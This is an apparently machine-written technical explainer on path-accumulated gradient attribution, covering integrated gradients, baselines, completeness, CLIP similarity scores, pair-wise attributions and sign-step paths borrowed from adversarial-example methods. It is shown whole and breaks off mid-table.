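# Path-accumulated gradient attribution: explaining a score by adding up gradients along a sign-step path

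## Gradients, baselines and paths

Path-accumulated gradient attribution explains a single number that a neural network has computed. Typically, this is a similarity score, such as the 0.8 a model might return after comparing a photograph with a caption or one sentence with another. The aim is to find which pixels or words produced that score. The technique moves the input in many small steps, measures at each step how strongly the score responds to changes in each part of the input, and adds up the results to give each pixel or word a credit.

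The model does not show how much each part of the input contributes to its score. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses CLIP, a popular model that turns images and captions into comparable vectors, to predict where people look in a picture while listening to a sentence. CLIP's similarities were not enough for this purpose until they were split among image patches and words. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) gives an example for text, in which two sentences have a similarity of 0.82 and the method spreads it over a table with one number for every pair of word pieces. With 500 steps, the table's sum comes within about a thousandth of the similarity.

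A simpler way to handle two inputs than a table of pairs is to hold one fixed, so that the similarity becomes a function of the other alone. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) does this by fixing the text and explaining only the image. The gaze researchers reject this shortcut, arguing that a similarity arises from interactions between the two inputs. It seems acceptable as long as one reads the pixel attributions as conditional on the given caption.

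The *score* is the single number to explain, such as a similarity, a class probability or a loss. The input is a long list of numbers, and each entry is one *dimension*, such as the brightness of one colour in one pixel or one entry in the vector that stands for a word. An *attribution* gives every dimension its share of a change in the score. To get a figure for a whole pixel or word, people usually add up the shares of its dimensions.

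A change starts at a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever one is asking about. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by analogy with how people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The paper uses a black image as the baseline for vision models and all-zero word vectors for text. It also recommends a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the shares add up to nearly the whole score.

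### What a single gradient misses

The gradient of a score at a given input is a list of slopes, one per dimension. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that dimension increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Deep-learning software computes them all in one backward pass through the network, even for an image with tens of thousands of pixels, so a map of the gradient at the explained input (a *plain gradient map*) is the obvious method to try.

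Even in a linear model, an input's slope differs from its share of the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates this with a forecast of someone's capital, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums in two investments. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra euro adds more to the forecast if it goes into the second investment. But with 1,000 euros in the first investment and 50 in the second, the first accounts for 1,050 euros of the total and the second for only 500. Each share is the slope multiplied by the input's distance from its baseline, which is zero here.

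For a linear score that multiplication settles the matter. Neural networks bend, and Sundararajan and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. With 0 as the baseline and x = 2 as the input to explain, the score has risen by 1, and only x could have raised it. But the plain gradient map attributes none of this rise to x, because f is flat at x = 2 and its gradient there is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the distance of 2 from the baseline still gives zero.

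This is *saturation*. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues report, it makes plain gradients pick out irrelevant parts of an image.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to the image classifier VGG-16 and tracked its output for "barbell". The gradient changed much faster from frame to frame than the output did. An explanation built on one of those gradients would also change abruptly, so two frames that look almost the same could get quite different maps.

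### Adding up slopes along a path

Using the slopes along the whole stretch between the baseline and the input solves the problem of saturation. Between 0 and 2, the slope of f is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole rise in f.

With several dimensions, the slope along each one also depends on the values of the others. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, illustrate this with a firm that buys a part abroad. Its bill is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill rises by 86, from 4 to 90. If the firm multiplies each change by the slope at the new values, the total is 18 + 82.5 + 30 = 130.5, far more than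 the actual rise. With the slopes at the old values, the total is 1 + 44 + 2 = 47, which is far too little.

A path repairs the accounting. Let γ(t) be a route through input space that leaves the baseline x′ at t = 0 and arrives at the explained input x at t = 1. The share of dimension i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

At each point along the path, the method multiplies the score's gradient in dimension i by the rate at which dimension i is changing, and adds the product to a running total.

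That these shares add up correctly takes two lines to prove. Write g(t) = f(γ(t)) for the score as the input travels. By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

g′(t) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t)

which is exactly the sum of the quantities under the integrals. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 and applying the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

Σᵢ Aᵢ = g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′)

The attributions sum to the difference in score between the two ends of the path, a property called *completeness*. Ancona and colleagues note that it is also called "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency". The proof requires the gradient to exist at almost every point on the path. ReLU networks normally meet this condition despite their kinks, because a path usually crosses each kink at a single point.

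Nothing in the proof depends on the route, and this matters a great deal for anyone reading an attribution. The two ends fix the total; the route fixes how the total splits. Here is the import bill again, worked out for three routes and for the two shortcuts that use no path:

| How the shares are computed | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three change together, in a straight line | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |
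| Amount changes first, then price, then exchange rate | 1 | 55 | 30 | 86 |
| Exchange rate changes first, then price, then amount | 18 | 66 | 2 | 86 |
| Slopes at the new values only | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Slopes at the old values only | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |

The attribution to the manufacturing department, whose demand sets the amount, is either 1 or 18, depending on the order of events. The attributions add up to the total change along all three paths.

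### Integrated gradients and the telephone bill

The best-known choice of route is the straight line, γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Each dimension then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − xᵢ′, which comes out in front of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

This is *integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It multiplies the distance each dimension has moved by its average slope along the way. The method is still widely used, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) lists it as a standard tool for finding which words a language model's output depends on.

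The formula is older than its use on networks. In 1974 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of how to divide the proceeds of a game among a vast number of players, each too small to matter alone. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, applied it to an institution that buys telephone service in bulk and must charge its many small users "fair" rates that cover all costs. The institution was Cornell University, according to Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), who proposed the same prices for sharing the cost of shipping cargo. The price of each kind of call is its average marginal cost as demand for all kinds grows in proportion from zero to its actual level. That growth is a straight line from a zero baseline, and the requirement that the rates cover all costs is completeness.

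Sun and Sundararajan extended the idea from costs to changes in any function of several variables, and the 2017 paper applied it to deep networks. Serving more calls never lowers the total cost, so no caller can be charged a negative amount. A network's score, however, can fall as a dimension rises, so an attribution can be negative, which means that the dimension lowered the score along this path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this difference undermines one of the theorems that the 2017 paper borrowed from the economists, but completeness still holds.

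Attributions also depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses a small example to show why this isn't an error. The score is x₁·x₂ and the input is (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute half of the score to each dimension. With a baseline of (1, 0), they attribute all of it to the second dimension, because the first has the same value in the baseline and the input. Both baselines score 0, so anyone asking why the score is 1 rather than 0 has to specify which baseline they mean.

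One drawback of using a path is that regions far from the explained point can affect the attribution. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) built a function of two variables with a single localized bump, fixed the point to explain well away from it, and moved the bump in a circle around the baseline. The integrated gradients changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the explained point, although the function near that point had not changed. They call these effects "shadows". The problem can be worse in language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the largest gradients occurred near the zero baseline, where the input resembles no real text, so this part of the path dominated the sum.

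### The general loop

Nobody can work out the integral exactly for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum over a finite number of steps. Samek and colleagues write the procedure in its barest form. Pick a sequence of points along the path; at each point, multiply the gradient, dimension by dimension, by the displacement to the next point; add the result to a running total. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ABE*, a software toolkit that combines 17 attribution methods, give a version in which the points need not be known beforehand:

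```
A = 0
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of the score at x
    d = displacement chosen for this step
    A = A + g * d        (dimension by dimension)
    x = x + d
return A
```

With four rounds and a displacement of 0.5, the loop visits x = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on the saturating function from earlier. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0 and 0 (software conventionally takes the slope of ReLU to be 0 at the kink), so the credits are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which correctly sum to 1. Three rounds with a displacement of 2/3 would have given 4/3, because the second step starts on the slope and ends on the flat part. The sum is only guaranteed to approach the integral as the steps shrink.

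Methods in this family differ in the line that sets `d`. Zhu and colleagues allow any rule that keeps each displacement small enough for the gradient to predict the change in score. If `d` is always the same fraction of the distance from the baseline to the input, the loop computes integrated gradients. The rule can also use the gradient `g` to set `d`, so that the path is determined as the loop runs. The *sign step* does this by moving every dimension by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

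Paths of this second sort commonly start at the explained input, and their last point serves as the baseline. The loop is the same, but the credits now add up to the score at the baseline minus the score at the explained input. Reading them as shares of the original score requires reversing their signs.

### What people use attributions for, and what needs further tests

Much of the practical use of integrated gradients is debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. They found that the model sensibly relied on "how many" to expect a number, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry model, several atoms of one molecule received identical credits despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues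 (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, list higher-stakes applications of integrated gradients and related methods, including clinical trials, alerts in intensive care and cancer diagnosis. More recently, researchers have applied the same integral to a model's internal neurons to trace which of them a given output depends on, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

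Most of these users want to know what happens if something changes, which an attribution does not show. In the saturation example, x gets the full credit of 1 at x = 2, yet a small change to x in either direction leaves the score unchanged. The opposite happens with f(x) = x(2 − x), a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The score is 0 at both ends, so completeness forces the attribution to be 0, although the score at x = 2 is falling at a rate of 2. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks and a broad class of methods that includes integrated gradients, someone who infers the model's response to a change from the attribution alone cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. They point to a clinical-trial study in which researchers took attributions near zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the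 estimated survival benefit.

An attribution map can look right to a person and still misrepresent what the model computes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that attribution methods alone cannot determine what information a model uses, and that claims based on them need causal validation. For the photograph and its caption, that means altering the pixels with the most credit and checking whether the score of 0.8 changes.

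## Choosing the score to explain

An attribution divides up the change in one number, so the first step is to choose that number. For a photograph and a caption, CLIP can produce at least three: the cosine of their embeddings, their dot product, and the probability of this caption in a list of alternatives. Maps made from these scores can differ in which pixels they mark as important, and even in whether they show a given pixel raising or lowering the match.

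### Cosine and dot product

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into an *embedding*, a vector of several hundred numbers. Let z be the embedding of the item to explain and r the embedding of the other item, which stays fixed. The two usual similarity scores are

dot product = r·z = Σₖ rₖzₖ

cosine = r·z / (|r| |z|)

The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors and runs from −1 to 1. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by both vectors' lengths. Scaling r to length 1 leaves the cosine unchanged and turns the dot product into |z| times the cosine. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) treats this intermediate score as a separate similarity function.

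The length of an embedding can carry information. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) reports that image models trained with cosine-based objectives produced shorter embeddings for images unlike their training data. So a dot-product attribution may partly explain how similar the photograph is to the training data, as well as how well it matches the caption. CLIP's own matching score is the cosine, so it is the natural score to explain when asking why CLIP matched these two items.

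The gradient of the dot product with respect to z is simply r. For the cosine s, with r scaled to length 1 and ẑ = z/|z|, the quotient rule gives

∇s = (r − s·ẑ) / |z|

The subtraction removes the part of r that points along z, leaving only the part at a right angle to z. Draganov and colleagues also give the gradient's length, sin φ/|z|, where φ is the angle between r and z. This length shrinks as the embedding gets longer and is zero for a perfect match. A path that starts by comparing an image with itself therefore has no gradient to follow.

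To get from the embedding back to the pixels, the chain rule multiplies this vector by the encoder's own slopes. If xᵢ is one dimension of the input,

∂s/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂zₖ/∂xᵢ) · (rₖ − s·ẑₖ) / |z|

The matrix of all the slopes ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ is the encoder's *Jacobian*. Software gets the sum without ever writing the matrix out.

### Why cosine credits cancel

Take z = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), so that s = 0.6. The formula gives a gradient of (0.128, −0.096). Multiplying this by z in each dimension gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. With the dot product, the same multiplication gives 3 and 0, which sum to the score of 3.

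The cancellation happens for every embedding z. The sum of gradient times input measures the score's slope in the direction of z, and that slope is zero because stretching z doesn't change the cosine.

A straight path from the origin only stretches the embedding. The cosine is undefined at the origin and 0.6 everywhere after it, so there is no change along the path to distribute. Integrated gradients still gives nonzero credits, because the gradient is inversely proportional to the embedding's length and becomes very large near the origin. In the example, 50 evenly spaced steps credit the two dimensions with 1.73 and −1.73, and 500 steps credit them with 2.61 and −2.61. The credits grow without limit as the steps get finer. If the software returns a cosine of 0 at the origin to avoid dividing by zero, a completeness check will show that 0.6 is missing. If the path starts slightly away from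 the origin, the check passes even though the credits are still meaningless.

The same thing happens at the level of pixels if the encoder has no biases (the constants that layers add to their outputs) and otherwise uses only ReLU and similar operations, so that doubling the input doubles the output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that integrated gradients from a zero baseline then equal gradient times input, so one backward pass replaces dozens. More generally, if a score grows as the k-th power of the input's scale, with k at least 1, its integrated gradients equal gradient times input divided by k. This covers a dot product with a fixed r, where k = 1, but not a cosine, where k = 0.

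Most encoders have biases, and these make a large difference. Hesse and colleagues compared gradient times input with integrated gradients on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The two methods differed by 79 to 98 percent on average in three ordinary classifiers, but by at most 1.2 percent after the networks were retrained without biases. The cosine will therefore usually change along a path from a zero image in an ordinary encoder, and the method can distribute that change among the pixels.

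Transformers can bring the problem back further up. They contain LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard spread, so doubling the vector that enters it has practically no effect on anything downstream. Someone who attributes a CLIP score to the vector entering the last LayerNorm will see gradient times input cancel whichever similarity they use. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, work at this point in the network, where they split the image's vector into thousands of components and multiply each component's activation by its gradient. They show that each credit is approximately proportional to

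(alignment of the component with the text) − s · (alignment of the component with the image embedding)

which has the same shape as the cosine gradient. A component that points exactly the same way as the whole image embedding gets a credit of zero, however well it matches the text. That is odd to look at but correct, because removing a little of that component would shorten the embedding without turning it.

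One solution is to use a baseline whose embedding points in a different direction, such as that of a blank or neutral image, so that the cosine changes along the path. Another is to freeze the length at its value for the explained item, |z₀|, and attribute r·z/|z₀|. With the origin as the baseline, the two dimensions in the example then get 0.6 and 0, which sum to the cosine. The drawback is that the second dimension gets nothing, although raising it would turn the embedding away from r and lower the real cosine.

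### One item fixed, or both

Everything so far holds r fixed and explains one item. The result is either a map over the photograph or a list of credits for the caption's words. Even together, these don't show which word matched which region.

Suppose a photograph has a dog patch and a ball patch, and its caption has the words "dog" and "ball". One model adds 0.4 to the similarity for "dog" with the dog patch and 0.4 for "ball" with the ball patch. A second model matches them wrongly, adding 0.4 for "dog" with the ball patch and 0.4 for "ball" with the dog patch. Both models give a similarity of 0.8, and in both, each patch and each word gets a credit of 0.4. The models differ only in a table that gives the credit for each pair of word and patch.

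Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from the case where such a table is exact. If the encoder just multiplies its input by a matrix W, the dot product of two embeddings is

⟨Wx, Wx′⟩ = Σᵢⱼ ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ · xᵢ · x′ⱼ

where Wᵢ is the i-th column of W. Every term contains one dimension from each item, so the pairs are already there. (Here x′ is the second item, not a baseline.)

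For a deep network, they explain each of the embedding's dimensions separately. Let Rᵢₖ be the credit of input dimension i for the embedding entry zₖ, and R′ⱼₖ the same for the second item. The credit for a pair is

Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rᵢₖ · R′ⱼₖ

If the credits for each embedding entry sum to that entry, the pair credits sum to the dot product Σₖ zₖz′ₖ. Eberle and colleagues' method, BiLRP, computes the single credits with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output value backwards through the network and divides it at every layer by a fixed rule. They prove that BiLRP's pair credits sum to the similarity for ReLU networks without biases. Using gradient times input for the single credits also works in theory, but the results are noisy because gradients in deep networks are noisy, and LRP did better in their experiments.

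Computing the table takes one backward run per embedding dimension for each item, which is manageable. The table's size is a bigger problem, because two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies BiLRP to learned image representations, pools the pixel pairs into patch pairs and leaves out those near zero.

*Integrated Jacobians* use a path instead of LRP. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* introduced them for pairs of sentences that go through the same encoder. The method averages the encoder's Jacobian along a straight line from a baseline to each sentence, then combines the two averages. For inputs a and b with baselines a₀ and b₀, the pair credit is

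Aᵢⱼ = (a − a₀)ᵢ · Σₖ JᵃₖᵢJᵇₖⱼ · (b − b₀)ⱼ

and the whole table sums to

f(a, b) − f(a₀, b) − f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b₀)

This is the similarity only if the last three terms cancel out. The researchers ensured this by subtracting the baseline's embedding from every embedding, which puts the baseline at the zero vector. A zero vector cannot be normalised, so they also had to replace the cosine in the model with a dot product and then fine-tune the model. Their best adjusted model had a rank correlation of 85.9 with human similarity judgements, against 87.6 for its unmodified counterpart. The loss is small, but the explanation applies to the adjusted model rather than the one somebody may already be using.

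Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, do not change the model. They use a black image and a string of padding tokens as baselines and assume that all three extra terms are close to zero. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that, for text, the approximate version correlates sufficiently with the exact one. With CLIP, this assumption can be checked by computing the three terms, which takes a few forward passes. If a black image has a similarity of 0.2 with the caption, the table does not break down the full score.

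### What people do with CLIP

Summing the CLIP table over embedding dimensions gives one number for each pair of word and image patch, so a user can select a word and see its map. Moeller and colleagues did this for photographs containing two different objects, both mentioned in the caption. The credit between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1 percent of cases, and the credit between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6 percent. CLIP therefore often lowers its score for a mismatched pair, and a single map over the photograph would hide this by adding the words' credits together. The exceptions tended to come from scenes such as tennis courts and kitchens, where the same objects often appear together.

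These credits apply to a late hidden layer rather than the pixels, because tracing them back to the pixels takes a lot of computation. By that layer, each patch's vector contains information from other patches, so a high credit at one position does not prove that the evidence was at that position in the photograph.

*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs less computation. It uses the fact that CLIP's image embedding comes from a single summary vector, which an attention layer builds as a weighted sum of one "value" vector per patch. The method takes the gradient of the cosine with respect to the attention layer's output and uses it to weight the channels of each patch's value vector. It then multiplies the result by a softened measure of how much attention the patch received and sets negative results to zero. The measure is softened because the real attention weights are nearly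 all close to zero. Applying the same method to the text encoder gives a separate list of word credits.

Grad-ECLIP uses no path and does not satisfy completeness, and its last step discards any evidence against the match. Its maps still respond sensibly to the text. In one photograph of a person in the snow, the map for "holding" highlights the area around the hands, and the map for "standing" highlights the legs. For "banana", the map highlights the yellow area in a photograph and the curve in a pencil sketch. In deletion and insertion tests, Grad-ECLIP did better than most of the earlier CLIP methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. Single-word prompts are not a substitute for a pair table, because "holding" on its own has a different embedding from a sentence that contains it. The map explains the match with that one word, which may have had a different effect in the full caption.

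Methods that rely on the last layer's value vectors may not carry over to larger models. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) reports experiments on CLIP and the newer encoders SigLIP-2 and MetaCLIP-2, but omits MaskCLIP's results on the two-billion-parameter MetaCLIP-2 because they were uninterpretable. MaskCLIP compares the caption directly with each patch's value vector, and the researchers suspect that the model's 32 layers had mixed each patch's information across the whole image. Grad-ECLIP uses the same kind of vectors, so it would be worth checking on the larger model too.

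For questions about both inputs, pair explanations are the more active line of research. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) computes pair credits with an interaction index from game theory, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* uses integrated Jacobians.

### Logit, probability or loss

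A classifier has one raw output per class, called a *logit*. Softmax turns the logits ℓ into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss for class c is the negative logarithm of its probability:

F_c = exp(ℓ_c) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

L = −log F_c

CLIP also works as a classifier if it compares an image with one caption per class and uses the similarities, multiplied by a constant, as logits. The choice between the three scores then applies to CLIP too.

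Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a small example to show how much the choice of score matters in *MFABA*, a method that attributes along a path across the classifier's decision boundary. The logits for classes A, B and C start at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 and end at 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6, so the model's answer changes from C to B along the path.

| Score for class C | Start of path | End of path | Change to distribute |
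| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Softmax probability | 0.356 | 0.338 | −0.017 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.034 | 1.084 | +0.05 |
| Logit of C minus logit of B | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The model stopped choosing C even though C's logit rose. Zhu and colleagues regard an attribution of the logit as an error in such a case and use the softmax output instead. "Error" seems too strong, because an attribution that sums to +0.05 correctly describes the rise in the logit. But it doesn't explain why the model stopped choosing C. All three logits rose by 0.1, and then B and C traded places. A shift shared by all the logits doesn't affect the softmax output or the difference between two logits. The difference is probably the better score for explaining why the model chose C over B in particular.

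Between probability and loss, the difference is more subtle. By the chain rule,

∇L = −(1/F) · ∇F

Zhu and colleagues point out that the factor 1/F affects only the gradient's length, not its direction. That is true at any single point (apart from the minus sign), but the factor changes along the path. If F falls from 0.9 to 0.1, 1/F grows from 1.1 to 10, so a late step counts about nine times as much as an early one with the same change in probability.

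Suppose changing one dimension lowers F from 0.9 to 0.5, and then changing a second lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1. An attribution of the probability gives each dimension −0.4, while an attribution of the loss gives them 0.59 and 1.61, so the second dimension has 73 percent of the total. Neither attribution is wrong, but the loss gives more weight to changes made after the probability of the class has already fallen.

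The scores also go flat in different places. As the class's own logit rises, the probability F changes at a rate of F(1 − F) and the loss at a rate of −(1 − F). At F = 0.999 both rates are about 0.001 in size, so both scores start with tiny gradients if the model is very confident. At F = 0.001 the probability is flat again, but the loss's rate is close to its maximum size of 1. Softmax never flattens the logit, though other parts of the network can.

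Some scores don't belong to any class. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) look for tumours in microscope slides by attributing the squared distance between the current logits and those of a baseline taken from healthy tissue. The credits sum to that squared distance, and a positive credit means that the feature moved the logits away from the baseline's, in whatever direction. In the three-class example the squared distance is 0.035, but raising all three logits by 0.1 would produce 0.03 without changing any probability. With a healthy baseline, the distance plausibly reflects the tumour, but the score does not guarantee this.

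With a loss, higher is worse, and signs are easy to mix up. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* attributes the cross-entropy loss, with the original image as the baseline and a compressed copy as the explained input. Its colour key shows negative credits in red and labels them as places where compression raised the loss. In its tables, however, a positive total means that the loss rose. For a truck whose probability fell from 0.0900 to 0.0401, the total is +0.81, which matches the rise in the loss.

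### Following one function and crediting another

A path needs some rule for where to go next, and that rule can use a different function from the score. In the ABE toolkit, Zhu and colleagues keep the two apart. One line of their loop chooses the displacement, and another computes the quantity whose gradient earns credit. Written out with both functions, the loop becomes

```
repeat T times:
    p = gradient of the path function at x
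    g = gradient of the attributed score at x
    d = displacement chosen from p
    A = A + g * d        (dimension by dimension)
    x = x + d
```

The proof of completeness works for any path, so with small enough steps the credits still sum to the change in the attributed score, regardless of how much the path function changes. One can climb the loss to reach the decision boundary quickly while attributing the probability, or, as in IG2, follow a distance between internal representations while attributing the class score. Using two different functions normally requires two backward passes per step, but loss and probability need only one because their gradients differ by the known factor −1/F.

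The signs of the credits do depend on which function the path follows. Suppose the path takes sign steps of 0.01 uphill, and at some point the attributed score has the gradient (0.3, −0.2). If the path follows that same score, it moves the first dimension up and the second down, and the credits are 0.003 and 0.002. No credit can be negative in this case, because every step moves each dimension in the direction that raises the score. If the path follows another function whose gradient is (0.5, 0.1), both dimensions move up and the credits are 0.003 and −0.002. A negative credit means that the gradients of the two functions have opposite signs in that dimension.

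In the special case where the path climbs the loss but the credits are for the probability, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so every credit is zero or negative. Reversing the signs, to read the credits as shares of the probability that the model lost, makes them all zero or positive. A reader might then conclude that every pixel supported the class. But the signs would be the same for any image and any model, because each step moves every pixel in whichever direction lowers the probability of the class.

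## The sign-based update, step by step

In ABE, Zhu and colleagues derive the sign step by finding the small displacement d that raises the score f the most when no dimension may change by more than the step size η.

To first order, a small displacement changes the score by

f(x + d) − f(x) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope in dimension i. Each term involves one dimension only, so one can maximise them separately. With dᵢ anywhere between −η and η, the product gᵢdᵢ reaches at most η|gᵢ|, and it gets there when dᵢ has its full size and the same sign as gᵢ. The best displacement is therefore

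dᵢ = η · sign(gᵢ)

and the predicted rise in the score is η Σᵢ|gᵢ|. That sum of absolute slopes is the *L1 norm* of the gradient, written ‖g‖₁. A dimension whose slope is exactly zero stays where it is, because software sets sign(0) to 0.

### Where the sign step comes from

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a way to fool classifiers. They wanted to explain why a network can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to see, and they started with a linear score, w·x. If the image has n dimensions and the weights have an average magnitude of m, a sign step of size ε changes the score by εmn. The total change grows with n even when the step in each dimension is tiny, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions.

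Their *fast gradient sign method* applies the same step once, to a network's loss. For a linear classifier, the reasoning is exact. On a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent.

The displacement itself explains very little, because every pixel has moved by the same amount and so the pixels can't be ranked by how far they moved. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the displacement from this experiment and remarked that a person would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

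Rahnama and Tseng (2021) use the displacement as the explanation in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, but their steps are proportional to the gradient, so sensitive pixels move further. They repeated the attack on ImageNet images where it had succeeded, this time changing only some of the pixels. Changing the 30 percent that had moved furthest reduced the classifier's accuracy to 7 percent, while changing the other 70 percent left it at 88 percent. With sign steps, information about which pixels are sensitive has to come from the sizes of the gradients.

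### The loop and what it adds up

The sign step changes only the line of the general loop that sets the displacement:

```
d = eta * sign(g)
```

As before, each round adds `g * d` to the running total and moves the input by `d`.

A number multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, so the credit that dimension i earns in one step is

gᵢ · η · sign(gᵢ) = η|gᵢ|

Over the whole run,

Aᵢ = η Σₜ |gᵢ(xₜ)|  and  Σᵢ Aᵢ = η Σₜ ‖g(xₜ)‖₁

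So the attribution is a sum of gradient sizes, and the path only decides where the loop measures them.

A loop copied from a paper may be missing η, so it is worth checking. The pseudocode in MFABA, for example, lists a learning rate among its inputs, but its update adds only the sign of the gradient. Taken literally, this update would move every pixel by 1, the entire range of an image with values from 0 to 1.

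The identity also requires the step and the credit to use the same gradient, and several published variants change one of them. MFABA (Zhu and colleagues) averages the gradients at the start and end of each step, so a dimension can receive a negative credit if its slope changes sign in between. *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) averages the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the input and uses this average for both the step and the credit, so the credits are η times the size of the averaged slope. The paper also describes recomputing the gradient for the credit alone, in which case the two gradients can differ in sign.

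A follow-up paper, *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses update rules from other attacks instead. One of these rules divides each new gradient by its L1 norm and adds it to a running total of earlier ones. If the normalized gradient is also used to compute the attributions, without the running total, the attributions from each step sum to exactly η, regardless of how much the score changed.

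### Opposing evidence disappears

The plain loop increases the same score that it attributes, so none of its credits can be negative, and the map cannot separate evidence against the match from evidence for it. Suppose a caption mentions a dog and the photograph also contains a cat whose face lowers the similarity. Removing the cat's features would raise the score, so the path starts to remove them. They receive positive credit for this, so they look the same on the map as the dog's features.

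In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) criticize M2IB, another CLIP method, for measuring importance with a quantity that is never negative. In their example, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the subject is a dog. The same criticism applies to sign-step credits. Their alternative scales all the features in a hidden layer by one common factor, which amounts to a straight path, and it can identify features that count against the match.

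Absolute values also keep noise from cancelling. Suppose an object covers 5,000 dimensions with slopes of about 0.1, and the other 145,000 dimensions have slopes of about 0.01 with random signs. In each step, the object receives a total credit of 500η and the background receives 1,450η. The background will look faint on a heat map, but it has nearly three-quarters of the total credit. On a path where the displacements are unrelated to those random signs, most of the background's credits would cancel.

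A dimension can receive credit even if it ends at its starting value. If its slope changes sign because the other dimensions have moved, it may rise for ten steps and then fall for ten, receiving credit at every step.

### A linear score

For a linear score w·x, the gradient is w everywhere, so T sign steps give dimension i a credit of ηT|wᵢ|. The input's value has dropped out. The integrated gradients of Sundararajan and colleagues give wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which depends on the value and on the baseline. Here are both for a score with three dimensions:

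| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 3 | −2 | 1 | |
| Input | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
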